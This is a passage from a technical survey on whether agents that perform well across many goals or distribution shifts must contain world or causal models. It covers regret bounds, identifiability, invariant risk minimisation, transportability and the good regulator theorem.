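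The questioner recovers the whole world model by repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome. The proof uses only about n goals for each combination, so the agent does not need to be good at every goal in the family.

### Why immediate goals require no world model

An agent whose goals all concern the next step can be optimal without such a model. If the robot has to be on the other side of the door after one step and it pushes instead of pulling, we can infer only that pushing is at least as likely to work. The probabilities of success could be 0.9 for pushing and 0.8 for pulling, or 0.1 and 0. Richens and colleagues prove that an optimal agent's choices among immediate goals place no limit on any single transition probability. The same choices would also be optimal in an environment where all actions have the same effects, and a given outcome in that environment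 could have any probability from 0 to 1.

An immediate goal makes the agent compare two unknown probabilities. In the either-or goal, the two probabilities depend on the same unknown P and add up to 1, so the agent's choice shows whether each is above or below 1/2.

An optimal policy for a single long-term goal also contains little information about the environment. According to *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026), the amount for one reward function is the number of states times the logarithm of the number of actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, while the environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities.

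### Recovering a model from agents that fail some goals

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. Each agent learned a model of the environment from 500 to 10,000 random steps and planned with it. The recovery algorithm had access only to the agent's choices.

The experiment used simpler either-or goals, in which the agent bets on a run of successes or a run of failures. If the sticking door opens with probability 0.3, an optimal robot bets on three failures in a row (0.343) rather than one opening (0.3), but on one opening rather than four failures in a row (0.240). Only opening probabilities between about 0.28 and 0.32 fit both choices.

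The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities, with ten agents for each amount of training.

| Maximum goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

The agents had a regret of 1 on some goals at every depth and amount of training, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The algorithm still recovered a good model from well-trained agents.

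A small error in an agent's model is enough to cause such failures. Suppose the door opens with probability 0.7, but the robot acts as if it were 0.6. It has to choose between 50 openings in a row and 25 failures in a row. According to its model, the failures are more likely, so it bets on them. In reality, they are about 200,000 times less likely than the openings. The robot's regret as a fraction of the optimum is almost 1, although its estimate of P is off by only 0.1. (As an absolute difference, its regret is negligible, because both bets almost always lose.)

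The errors in the table hardly fall beyond depth 50. With deeper goals, the algorithm recovers the agent's own model more precisely, so the remaining error probably comes from that model. The experiment shows that the algorithm can recover a model from an agent that has one. All of the agents planned with an explicit model, so the experiment does not test whether other kinds of agent acquire one.

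### New goals compared with new environments

An agent that can pursue every goal in one environment may still fail when the environment changes. Richens and colleagues consider a state with two variables, X and Y, where X causes Y within the same time step. To plan for any goal, an agent needs only the joint probabilities of the next X and Y after each action. Almost any such probabilities fit both causal directions, as in the lamp example, so the agent doesn't need to know which direction is correct.

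The direction matters once someone intervenes on X or Y. Richens and colleagues therefore conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge of the environment than pursuing new goals. They suggest this difference may be part of a hierarchy like Pearl's, in which different abilities require different degrees of causal knowledge.

The example does show that new environments require knowledge that new goals do not, since an agent with many goals in one environment can be ignorant of how simultaneous variables affect each other. But "strictly more" also implies that an agent robust to every shift knows everything that an agent with many goals must know, and this can be false in mediated tasks. If the guess in the guessing task may influence X, an agent with a single goal could be optimal under every shift without knowing whether its guess had any effect. An agent that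 had to pursue either-or goals about X would need to know how likely X was to be 0 after each guess.

### Average regret and random choices

Nayebi also uses either-or goals, but averages regret over all transitions and all values of k. The agent may choose at random. The proof starts with a lemma about a single bet.

Suppose the better of two options succeeds with probability u and the worse with probability v. An agent that chooses the worse option with probability w has a regret of w(u − v), which as a fraction of the optimum is

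δ = w(u − v)/u.

In an either-or goal, the two probabilities add up to 1, so they can be written as ½ + m and ½ − m, where m is the margin. The formula then becomes

δ = w × 4m/(1 + 2m).

For example, if the options succeed with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, m is 0.3 and δ is 0.75w. An agent with a regret of 0.03 on this bet chooses the worse option 4 per cent of the time. The fraction 4m/(1 + 2m) grows with m, so on every bet with a margin of at least γ,

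w ≤ δ/c(γ), where c(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ).

The lemma says little about close bets, but few values of k produce them. The number of successes in N attempts usually falls near its average, so the margin is small only for values of k within a few standard deviations of it. To estimate P, the questioner adds up the agent's probabilities of betting on "more than k" over all k, subtracts a half and divides by N. For an optimal agent, this sum is simply the median. Nayebi proves that the average error over all transitions is at most

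t/√N + δ̄/c(γ) + a term of order 1/N, where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)).

Here δ̄ is the average regret. The first term covers the close bets, and the second covers the rest. The bound holds for any γ between 0 and ½, so we can choose the value that minimises it. With γ = 0.3, c is 0.75 and t is 2. If N = 10,000 and δ̄ = 0.02, the average error is at most 0.02 + 0.027 = 0.047, ignoring the last term. With N = 100, the bound is 0.227.

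A robot with a slightly wrong model can have low average regret even when no useful worst-case bound holds for it. Suppose the door opens with probability 0.70, but the robot acts as if the probability were 0.72. With 10,000 attempts, it bets wrongly for values of k between about 7,000 and 7,200, which are 2 per cent of all values of k. At k = 7,190, it bets that the door will open more than 7,190 times. The probability of that is about 0.00002, so its regret there is almost 1. Its average regret over all values of k is still below 0.02.

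The same robot shows why the term δ̄/c(γ) doesn't shrink as N grows. It bets wrongly on about 2 per cent of the goals however many attempts they allow, and the error in its model remains 0.02. Deeper goals can compensate for a high failure rate under a worst-case bound, but under an average bound only lower regret can reduce this part of the error.

### When the agent cannot see the state

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, keeps the worst-case bound but lets the agent choose at random and hides some or all of the state. As in the guessing task, tossing a coin satisfies a bound of 0.5 and reveals nothing, so the theorem requires δ to be below 0.5. The error bound is also looser, at about 0.22 with P = 0.5, 25 attempts and δ = 0.25, compared with 0.12 for agents that see the state and never choose at random. For agents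 that never choose at random, Cifuentes shows that bets on a run of successes or a run of failures are enough, and the error then shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n.

Even an agent that sees nothing must know the transition probabilities to satisfy this bound. The goals have no time limit, so the robot can move at random until it has pushed the door ten times. The only decision that matters is its first turn, which depends on P. The robot may never find out that it has achieved its goal. A blind agent needs to know the transition probabilities because the goals refer to the hidden state. Cifuentes points out that if goals referred only to observations, an agent that always saw the same thing could be optimal without knowing anything about the environment. A penalty for taking a long time might also make the theorem false.

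Nayebi instead considers what an agent has to predict about its own observations. A test consists of a sequence of actions and a set of possible results, and the agent bets on whether the result will be in that set. By the betting lemma, an agent with low average regret rarely bets wrongly when the margin is large. If its average regret is 0.03 and half of the tests have a margin of at least 0.3, it bets wrongly on those tests at most 8 per cent of the time.

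An optimal agent makes the same bet whether a result has a probability of 0.6 or 0.9, so such bets do not reveal the probability. To find it, Nayebi has the agent choose between betting on the result and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Varying that chance shows where the agent switches, much as mixing two interventions did for Richens and Everitt. With K evenly spaced lotteries, the average squared error of the estimated probabilities is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). For δ̄ = 0.01 and K = 10, this bound is 0.0225, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.15. With only one lottery, the typical error could be 0.5 even for an optimal agent.

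The lemma also shows what the agent must remember. Suppose two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite bets, each with a margin of at least γ. An agent with the same memory after both histories has to bet the same way in each case. Its probabilities of betting wrongly add up to 1, so its average regret on the pair is at least c(γ)/2, or 0.375 for γ = 0.3. If this happens in a fifth of all cases, its overall average regret is at least 0.075. Yamin and colleagues' theorem about hidden shifts uses similar reasoning, but it requires low regret for every goal in every domain.

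Nayebi uses this result to show that if the tests come from several regimes that reverse the best bet, the agent must keep track of the regime, which Nayebi compares to the role of emotions in animals. Nayebi also derives from it that two agents with vanishing regret on the same tests must have equivalent memories, provided that neither stores anything the tests don't require. That condition is demanding, since a trained network may store much more than it needs.

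### Interventions but not counterfactuals

If choosing an action counts as an intervention, the recovered probabilities predict the effects of interventions, the second of Pearl's three levels. Nayebi notes that Richens and Everitt's theorems reach the same level under stronger assumptions about regret. Those theorems also cover outside changes to any variable that affects the utility, whereas Nayebi's result covers only the agent's own actions.

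Neither result extends to counterfactuals. Nayebi proves this for the goal-based approach with two models of a single step, which can be pictured as a button and a lamp. In the first model, the lamp is on if a hidden fair coin lands heads and off if it lands tails, and the button does nothing. The second model is the same except that pressing the button reverses the lamp's state. In both models, the lamp is on half the time whether or not the agent presses the button. Suppose the agent did not press it and the lamp came on. Had the agent pressed it, the lamp would still have come on in the first model but not in the second. Since the two models give the same probabilities for every action, an agent can be optimal on all the either-or goals without knowing which model is true.

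Nayebi concludes more generally from these results that performance on a set of tasks can force an agent to make the distinctions those tasks probe, but no others. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026), Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues similarly prove that an agent able to carry out a limited set of instructions, such as picking up any uncovered block, must have a partial world model that covers the relevant situations. In their tabletop robotics tasks, searching with a partial model earned higher rewards than searching with a full one. These experiments show that partial models are useful, but don't test whether capable agents need them.

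### Which guarantee real agents could satisfy

Real agents are unlikely to satisfy a worst-case bound over deep goals. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that, for any δ below 1, a deterministic, non-optimal agent whose actions depend only on its goal and the current state violates the bound on some sufficiently deep goal. Small shortfalls multiply over a long sequence, so an agent that achieves 95 per cent of the best possible success rate on one step, and repeats the same mistake 45 times, achieves about 10 per cent of the best possible rate on the whole sequence. An agent could still satisfy a bound up to a fixed depth, but Richens and colleagues' agents violated it even at depth 10.

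An average bound is much more realistic, and developers can estimate average regret from a random sample of tests, which they can't do for the worst case. But in a large environment, a low average may mean very little. For example, an agent could always bet on "at most k", as if no outcome ever happened. For an outcome with probability P, it would be wrong for only about a fraction P of the values of k. The probabilities of all the outcomes of an action add up to 1, so with 1,000 states they average 0.001. The agent's average regret would then be about 0.001, even though its bets don't depend on the environment at all. For the average to be informative, it must be well below one divided by the number of states, or the tests must focus on outcomes that are reasonably likely. Nayebi's results for partially observed environments avoid this problem by requiring each of the two bets to be clearly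 right in a minimum share of cases.

An average can also hide a crucial mistake. Lu and colleagues point out that success at a long task often depends on a few bottleneck steps, such as logging in to a website, while errors elsewhere may not matter. They therefore test one transition at a time, asking the agent to bet on exactly r or exactly r + 1 successes in n attempts. If the agent's failure rate on these goals is at most δ, the error in the recovered probability is at most

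1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

For n = 100, δ = 0.05 and P = 0.5, this is about 0.02. This result holds even if the agent is completely wrong about the rest of the environment.

In a maze with 625 states, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, and the agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, the agent often got stuck in loops. However, the method decides whether a transition passes by comparing the agent's choices with the transition's true probability, or a reliable estimate of it. Without that check, the choices could be misleading, because Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent performs badly on a set of goals, there is always a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent. The method can therefore certify an agent's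 knowledge only of parts of the environment that someone else already understands.

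## What inductive biases and training data the guarantee requires

A learner's policies come from its training data and inductive biases. If those policies satisfy a tight regret bound over the full family of shifts, they determine the causal model of the environment, so the data and biases together must determine it too. Richens and Everitt state in the slides for their 2024 talk that it is impossible to generalise if it is impossible to learn the causal model.

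### The identifiability constraint

Suppose a method's assumptions limit the environment to some class and, given data from any environment in that class, the method returns an optimal policy for every shift in the full family. If two of these environments have the same utility function and generate the same data, the method returns the same policies for both, and those policies must be optimal in both. Apart from rare exceptions, a full set of optimal policies fits only one causal model, so the two environments must have the same causal model, at least for the variables that affect utility. The data and the method's assumptions are therefore enough to identify that model.

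If the method only keeps regret below some small δ, the conclusion is approximate. Each environment's probabilities are within some error of those in the same recovered model, so the probabilities of two environments that generate the same data can differ by at most the sum of the two errors.

In transfer learning, the relevant data are the source and target data combined. Richens and Everitt conclude that transfer learning contains a "hidden causal discovery problem", where causal discovery means working out causal structure from data. Known impossibility results for causal discovery therefore also apply to transfer learning. If certain data are not enough to determine the causal structure, no method can use them to guarantee low regret over the full family of shifts.

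The constraint applies to guarantees, so a method without one can still succeed by luck. For example, a method that always assumes X causes Y may have zero regret wherever X does cause Y, because the assumption supplies information that the data lack.

### Which data settle the direction

In the lamp example, the right response to a flip of X depends on whether X is the switch that controls the lamp (Y) or a sensor that responds to it. The table shows what the agent would see in various kinds of data.

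| Data | If X causes Y | If Y causes X | Settles the direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y, no change | They agree 90% of the time | They agree 90% of the time | No |
| X only, after X is flipped | X is 1 half the time | X is 1 half the time | No |
| X only, after do(Y=1) | X is 1 half the time | X is 1 90% of the time | Yes |
| X and Y, after X is flipped | They agree 90% of the time | They agree 10% of the time | Yes |
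| X and Y, with X set by a coin toss | They agree 90% of the time | They agree 50% of the time | Yes |

Richens and Everitt note that unlabelled inputs from a target domain can in principle reveal the causal direction, but whether they do depends on the shift. Flipping X reveals nothing without labels, because X was already equally likely to be 0 or 1. After do(Y=1), a small sample is enough. A sample of 20 inputs with 18 ones is about 1,600 times as likely if Y causes X as if X causes Y.

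This inference requires knowing which variable someone changed. An intervention that set X to 1 in 80 per cent of cases and left it alone otherwise would also make X equal 1 in 90 per cent of cases, whatever the causal direction. The inference also requires ruling out hidden common causes. If a hidden variable determined both X and Y, X would stay evenly split after do(Y=1), just as it would if X caused Y, but copying X after a flip would be right only 10 per cent of the time.

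Even when the combined data identify the causal model, a method may fail to use them. An agent that knows someone has fixed Y at 1 can predict 1 without looking at X, so the inputs from that domain are useful only in other domains. A method that adapted to each domain separately, using only the source data and that domain's own inputs, still could not guarantee regret below 0.4 after the flip.

### Interventions and varied training domains

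Experiments are the most direct source of causal information. Richens and Everitt point out that agents that learn by trial and error always have some experimental data, because each decision is an intervention on the decision variable. In an unmediated task, however, the agent learns nothing from these experiments about how the other variables affect each other. It cannot find out whether the switch controls the lamp by guessing that the lamp is on. Either the agent or someone else has to operate the switch.

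Developers who train agents in simulation can intervene on any variable they choose, as when researchers moved the coin in some of CoinRun's training levels. But this provides information only about the variables they vary. In the maze experiment with the yellow diagonal line, varying the line's position would not have helped the agents learn whether colour or shape mattered.

Training domains can also differ in ways that nobody has recorded. Suppose the lamp agent has labelled data from a second domain, where X is 1 in 80 per cent of cases. For each value of X, Y still matches it 90 per cent of the time, but when Y is 1, X is now 1 with probability 0.97 instead of 0.9. If X causes Y, the only change needed to explain this is that the switch is on more often. If Y causes X, both how often the lamp is on and how the sensor responds to it must have changed. A learner that expects shifts to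 change few mechanisms would therefore conclude that X causes Y, although the data do not rule out that Y causes X.

In 2020, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a related bias toward the causal model that adapts fastest to new domains, reasoning that the correct model has fewer mechanisms to update. Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues examined this in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2021) for pairs of variables with K possible values each. If an intervention changes the distribution of the cause, the correct model has to update K parameters and the reversed model has to update K² + K, so with 20 values the counts are 20 and 420. They prove that the squared distance the parameters have to move, which largely determines how fast a model adapts, is at least K times as large for the reversed model.

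The advantage can disappear when the intervention is on the effect. Le Priol and colleagues found that the reversed model sometimes has a shorter distance to move, and in one set of simulations with 20 values it adapted faster. The correct model was still faster on average over an equal mix of interventions on the cause and on the effect. Speed of adaptation is therefore evidence about causal direction, but it can mislead a learner that doesn't know which variable changed.

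### Assumptions about mechanisms

Assumptions about how causes produce their effects can sometimes determine the direction of causation without interventions. Richens and Everitt cite 2008 work by Patrik Hoyer and colleagues on additive noise, the assumption that an effect equals a function of its cause plus noise independent of the cause.

For example, let X be 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and let Y be X plus the result of a coin toss, counted as 0 or 1. This fits the assumption with X as the cause, but not with Y as the cause. X must be 0 when Y is 0 and 2 when Y is 3, but it has two possible values when Y is 1 or 2. The uncertainty about X depends on Y, so X cannot be a function of Y plus independent noise. A learner that assumes additive noise can therefore conclude from the records alone that X causes Y.

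The same approach fails in the lamp example because the two directions fit equally well. Each variable equals the other except for a reversal with probability 0.1, and the reversals are independent of each variable. The form of the mechanism also matters for continuous variables. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, note that observational data are enough to identify every causal model if all relationships are linear, the noise is not normally distributed and there are no hidden common causes. Le Priol and colleagues point out that if the noise is normal, observational data are not enough to determine which of two linearly related variables is the cause.

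Additional variables can help too. Suppose a lamp has two switches that people set independently. In the records, the switches are unrelated overall but related when the lamp is on. If there are no hidden common causes and no influences that cancel exactly, the only graph that fits this pattern has an arrow from each switch to the lamp.

Data can refute such assumptions but not confirm them. In the example with X and the coin toss, a model in which Y causes X would produce the same records if the noise could depend on Y. Ibeling and Icard prove that no amount of experimental data can verify an assumption that would generally allow researchers to infer counterfactuals from experiments. A regret bound that depends on an unverifiable assumption holds only if the assumption is true.

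### Transportability theory

Two older bodies of theory might seem to have already shown that robust agents need causal knowledge. One is transportability theory, which studies when conclusions from one domain hold in another. The analyst draws a selection diagram, a causal graph with an extra node pointing to each variable whose mechanism may differ between the domains. According to *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026), the theory determines whether this diagram, experimental data from the source domain and observational data from the target domain together identify the answer to a given question about the target. If so, it also provides the formula for the answer.

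If X is the lamp's switch and only its mechanism may differ, the probability of Y given X is the same in both domains. The expected loss of a predictor f in the target domain is then

the sum over x and y of P*(x) × P(y | x) × loss(f(x), y),

where P* is the distribution of X in the target domain and P(y | x) comes from the source. If X is a sensor whose mechanism may differ, the probability of Y given X may change, and neither the source data nor unlabelled readings from the target determine the loss. An agent that knows the readings are flipped has more information than the diagram contains, because the diagram marks which mechanism may have changed but not how.

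Transportability theory starts from causal knowledge. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) assumes that enough is known about the structure of both domains to draw their causal diagrams. Richens and Everitt argue that this makes the theory unsuitable for proving that agents need such knowledge, because the conclusion would be circular if agents could use only assumptions in the form of a causal graph. Neural networks have many other biases, which might have been enough for low regret. Richens and Everitt's theorems place no restriction on the biases an agent may use.

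### The causal hierarchy theorem

The other body of theory concerns Pearl's three levels of association, intervention and counterfactuals. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim and colleagues prove the causal hierarchy theorem for structural causal models, in which each variable is a function of its causes and random noise. The theorem states that for almost every such model, answers to questions at a lower level do not determine all the answers at a higher one.

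For the step from association to intervention, every model, without exception, has an alternative that produces the same observations but gives a different effect for some intervention. If the variables are related, one can build this alternative by removing the arrows between them and making them all depend on a single hidden variable, as in the version of the lamp example with a hidden common cause. Bareinboim and colleagues add that the theorem means inferring causes from observations requires further assumptions, not that causal inference is impossible in general.

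Good decisions might not require predicting every effect, and Richens and Everitt give two further reasons why the hierarchy theorem does not imply theirs. The first is that the hierarchy theorem concerns what observational data cannot determine, while agents may also have experimental data. The second is that a proof that observational data are not enough for low regret would show only that agents need something more, not that they need causal knowledge.

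One theorem shows that observations alone do not determine the effects of interventions, and the other shows that optimal policies for the full family of shifts do determine them. Observations alone therefore do not determine those policies, so a robust agent must have had data from interventions or assumptions that made up for the lack of such data.

### Invariant risk minimisation

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) introduced invariant risk minimisation (IRM), an influential attempt to build a causal bias into neural network training. The learner has labelled data from several domains and looks for features of the input on which a single classifier is optimal in every training domain. With common loss functions, this means the features have the same relationship with the label in every domain. Among features that meet this condition, the learner chooses those that give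 the lowest average loss.

Suppose an agent predicts whether a lamp is on from a switch and a sensor, which err independently. The switch matches the lamp 75 per cent of the time in every domain. The sensor matches it 90 per cent of the time in one training domain and 80 per cent in another. Ordinary training produces a predictor that follows the sensor. IRM produces one that relies on the switch, because the sensor's reliability varies between domains. If the sensor's readings are reversed in a new domain and match the lamp only 10 per cent of the time, the ordinary predictor is right 10 per cent of the time and the IRM predictor 75 per cent.

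The IRM predictor still has a regret of 0.15 in the new domain, because predicting the opposite of the sensor would be right 90 per cent of the time. It has the same regret in the first training domain, where following the sensor would be right 90 per cent of the time. Even when IRM works perfectly and keeps accuracy stable, it does not guarantee low regret.

The original guarantee for invariant risk minimization (IRM), as summarised in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), covers linear models under certain conditions on the data and the training domains. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model in which some features have a fixed relationship with the label, while others, called environmental features, have a relationship with it that varies across domains. In the linear case, with unlimited data from each domain, IRM finds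 the right predictor if there are more training domains than environmental features. Otherwise it relies on environmental features.

An example with two domains and two environmental features shows why. Suppose that for positive examples the features average 3 and 1 in the first domain, and 1 and 3 in the second. For negative examples the signs are reversed, and the noise is the same throughout. Each feature varies between domains, but their sum averages 4 for positive examples in both, so IRM treats it as invariant. In a new domain where both features average −2 for positive examples, the sum predicts the wrong label. A third training domain would usually expose the problem, but with 1,000 environmental features the learner would need 1,001 domains.

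Non-linear models can fail even more badly. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor can score almost perfectly on IRM's training objective and behave almost exactly like the right predictor on the training domains, yet behave like an ordinarily trained model far from them. There, its accuracy is close to zero if the environmental features reverse their relationship with the label.

The practical version of IRM replaces the requirement of a single optimal classifier with an easier one. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) also found that this version can miss the intended invariance even in very simple problems and generalise worse than ordinary training, and that it is very sensitive to the particular sample of data.

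Later variations on IRM include methods that penalise differences in loss between domains, minimise regret within each domain, or favour sparse features. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) lists these methods and concludes that large gaps remain between IRM in theory and in practice. Rosenfeld and colleagues had already extended their negative results to several early alternatives. A bias towards invariance can't make up for training domains that don't separate stable features from unstable ones.

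### What form the information can take

The identifiability constraint concerns information and does not require a learner to construct a causal graph, have a particular architecture or contain a separate planning module. A table listing the best decision for every shift would satisfy the regret bound, as would a neural network that had learned the same decisions by trial and error in many domains.

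The biases need not look causal either. Suppose a designer gives the lamp agent the rule "if X is flipped, reverse your prediction". The rule does not mention causes, but it gives zero regret only if X is the sensor, so a designer with a good reason to choose it would have to know something that amounts to the causal direction. Richens and Everitt's result applies to neural networks in the same way, even though their biases are hard to describe. Any biases that produce low regret over the full family determine, together with the data, an approximately correct causal model.

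### Smaller families of shifts

A smaller family of shifts weakens the constraint. In the lamp example, an agent can handle every shift that fixes X or Y at a constant value without knowing the causal direction. When someone fixes Y, the agent names that value. When someone fixes X, copying it is the best policy if X causes Y, and no worse than any other if Y causes X. Only flips and certain mixtures require knowing the direction.

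Small shifts may require no causal knowledge. Suppose an intervention flips the sensor's reading with probability q. Copying it is then right with probability 0.9 − 0.8q, and remains the best policy until q reaches one half. In general, if utility lies between 0 and 1 and a shift changes the probability of any event by at most ε, every policy's expected utility changes by at most ε. The regret of an unchanged policy therefore rises by at most 2ε. For example, an agent that is optimal in training has regret of at most 0.1 under every shift with ε = 0.05.

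Smoothness can similarly limit error when inputs move outside the range seen in training. If the right answer changes by at most 2 for each unit of change in the input, and every new input is within 0.1 of a training input with a known answer, then copying the answer for the nearest training input gives an error of at most 0.2. This assumes that the relationship between inputs and answers has not changed.

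Symmetry can be enough to guarantee that regret does not rise under some large shifts. An image classifier whose output does not depend on an object's position keeps its accuracy when all the objects move ten pixels to the left. Moving them does not make them easier to recognise, so the classifier's regret does not rise. The designer has to know that an object's position does not affect what it is, but needs no other causal knowledge. The classifier may still have high regret under shifts that the symmetry does not cover, such as cows appearing on sand instead of grass.

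*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example in which the best predictor over a small family of shifts ignores the causes of the outcome, Y. Ten binary causes determine Y, except that a hidden factor reverses it 20 per cent of the time. A variable W records the hidden factor reliably in two source domains but not in the target. A variable Z is an effect of Y and usually equals it. Only the mechanisms of W and of the ten causes differ between domains. The table shows the error rates of three predictors.

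| Predictor uses | First source domain | Second source domain | Target domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The ten causes | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The predictor that uses only the causes is perfectly stable, but its regret is at least 19 percentage points in the first source domain and 16 in the target. The predictor that uses Z is nearly optimal in all three domains because the mechanism of Z never changes. If the family of shifts also included flipping Z, this second predictor's error rate in the target domain would rise to 96 per cent.

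Jalaldoust and colleagues compute an upper bound on a predictor's loss in a new domain when the data and the selection diagram do not determine that loss. They do this by searching for the causal model that gives the highest loss while remaining consistent with the data and the diagram. They also provide a method for finding the predictor with the lowest bound. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* has a similar aim and also derives guarantees for unknown target domains.

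A linear model in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, 2025) most clearly shows how much causal knowledge a smaller family requires. In this model, several features affect an outcome, hidden common causes may influence both the features and the outcome, and each domain adds a shift to the features. The training domains reveal the features' effects only in the directions in which those domains shifted them. If future shifts are in the same directions, the training data determine the predictor with the lowest worst-case loss, even though some of the effects remain unknown.

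Shifts in new directions can greatly increase the guaranteed worst-case loss. Suppose the known part of the effects has size 3 and the learner assumes that the total size is at most 5. The unknown part may then be as large as 4, since 3² + 4² = 5². Kostin and colleagues' theorem implies that, for any predictor, the guaranteed worst-case loss rises by at least 16 times the largest mean squared shift in the new directions. For large shifts, nearly all of this increase is regret, because a predictor that used the true effects would have the same loss whatever the size of the shift. If the new shifts are large enough, the best a learner can do is ignore the features in those directions.

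Kostin and colleagues tested this on measurements of gene activity in single cells, predicting the activity of one gene from that of three others. The training data included cells in which researchers had switched off one of the three, and the test data included varying proportions of cells in which they had switched off a different one. When the test data contained only the familiar intervention, methods designed for shifts in directions seen in training performed best. As the share of unfamiliar interventions grew, these methods fell further behind one that allowed for unknown effects.

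Another way to shrink the family is to leave out improbable domains. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that no method can generalise to arbitrary domains, and proposes quantile risk minimisation, which aims for low loss in most domains instead of all of them. For example, a developer might choose the predictor with the lowest 90th-percentile loss across domains. This requires training domains that are representative of those the system will face. The method also bounds loss rather than regret, and it guarantees nothing about the worst 10 per cent of domains.

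## Whether the agent itself holds the causal model

If an agent has a tight regret bound over the full family of shifts, anyone who can question it can calculate the causal model from its answers. It is less clear whether the agent itself stores that model and uses it to make decisions.

Richens and Everitt justify the word "learn" in their title by pointing out that such an agent has learned a policy for every shift, and that these policies together contain the same information as the causal model. Richens and colleagues make a similar claim about agents that pursue many goals, but add that their theorem does not show that an agent uses the model, for example to plan, and does not support deeper claims about what the agent knows.

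Two representations can be informationally equivalent however much computation it takes to derive one from the other. For example, the number 3,599 determines its prime factors, 59 and 61, but someone who has memorised 3,599 may not know them.

### The lookup table objection

A sceptic can object that a lookup table would also satisfy the theorems. Suppose the guessing agent has a table that lists the best guess for each mixture of do(X=0) and do(Y=1), as the weight q on do(X=0) rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001. The best guess is 1 in every row up to q = 0.714 and 0 in every row after that. Someone who understands this change can work out from it that P(Y=0 | X=0) is 0.7, to within 0.001. The agent finds the right row and reads off the guess without using that probability.

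The objection is right about how the agent decides, but filling in the table correctly takes the same information about the mechanism as building the causal model, because the row where the guess changes depends on the true probability. The theorems therefore constrain the information needed to produce a robust agent, whatever happens inside it.

This distinction matters for an old dispute in AI. In 1991 Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour does not require explicit representations, because the world is its own best model. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* notes that successful systems might still rely on implicit models. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. In reinforcement learning, however, "model-free" usually describes agents that learn what to do without building a separate model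 of the environment. The theorem allows such agents and excludes only those that do well on all the goals without acquiring the information a model would contain.

### Compactness and limited training data

One reply to the sceptic is that a realistic agent could not store the table. In the guessing task, X and Y each have four local interventions, which makes 16 combinations. A table of all their mixtures, with weights in steps of 1 per cent, would need about 2.4 billion billion entries, while the causal model needs only three probabilities and an arrow.

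However, some compact alternatives to the table are not causal models. The agent could store the probability that Y is 0 under each of the 16 combinations, average these numbers with the mixture's weights, and name 0 if the result is above a half. This rule is optimal for every mixture, but it does not separate how X arises from how X affects Y. Such shortcuts need much more storage as the environment grows. With twenty binary variables, the agent would have to store more than a trillion numbers, while a causal model in which each variable has at most two direct causes would need at most 80.

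Limited training data strengthens the reply. An agent that has practised in 1,000 domains and does well in a trillion others cannot have memorised all the answers, so it must have learned some regularity that connects them. That regularity must contain the information in the causal model, but the agent need not represent it as variables and arrows. Both arguments need assumptions beyond the theorems, which set no limit on an agent's memory or training data.

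### The good regulator theorem and its repair

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, made an earlier attempt to show that successful control requires a model. In their setting, the state of a system and the action of a regulator together determine an outcome. The regulator succeeds if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, meaning that it minimises the outcome's entropy. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in the same state.

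The main step of the proof shows that an optimal regulator never randomises between actions that lead to different outcomes. Suppose a regulator does this with two actions in some state, and that overall their outcomes have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, giving an entropy of 0.97 bits. If it chose the action with the more likely outcome a little more often in that state, so that the probabilities became 0.7 and 0.3, the entropy would fall to 0.88 bits. An optimal regulator may still randomise between actions with the same outcome, but it can settle on one of them without changing the entropy.

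Conant and Ashby call the resulting regulator a model because its actions are a function of the system's states. This is a very weak definition. Suppose that closing a shutter keeps a room at 20 degrees whatever the weather. A regulator that always closes the shutter is optimal, and its actions are a constant function of the weather, so it counts as a model of the weather. Richens and Everitt exclude this case from their theorems by assuming domain dependence. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that one could seemingly make almost any claim true, including their title, by adjusting the definitions, but they still conclude that a brain must form models of its environment to be a successful and efficient regulator.

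*Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* (2022) calls the main result correct but trivial. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so the regulator has nothing to reconstruct. Even when the regulator must infer the state, the argument shows only that it behaves as if it first estimated the state and then acted on the estimate. The lookup table objection applies here too. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) allows the outcome to be partly random.

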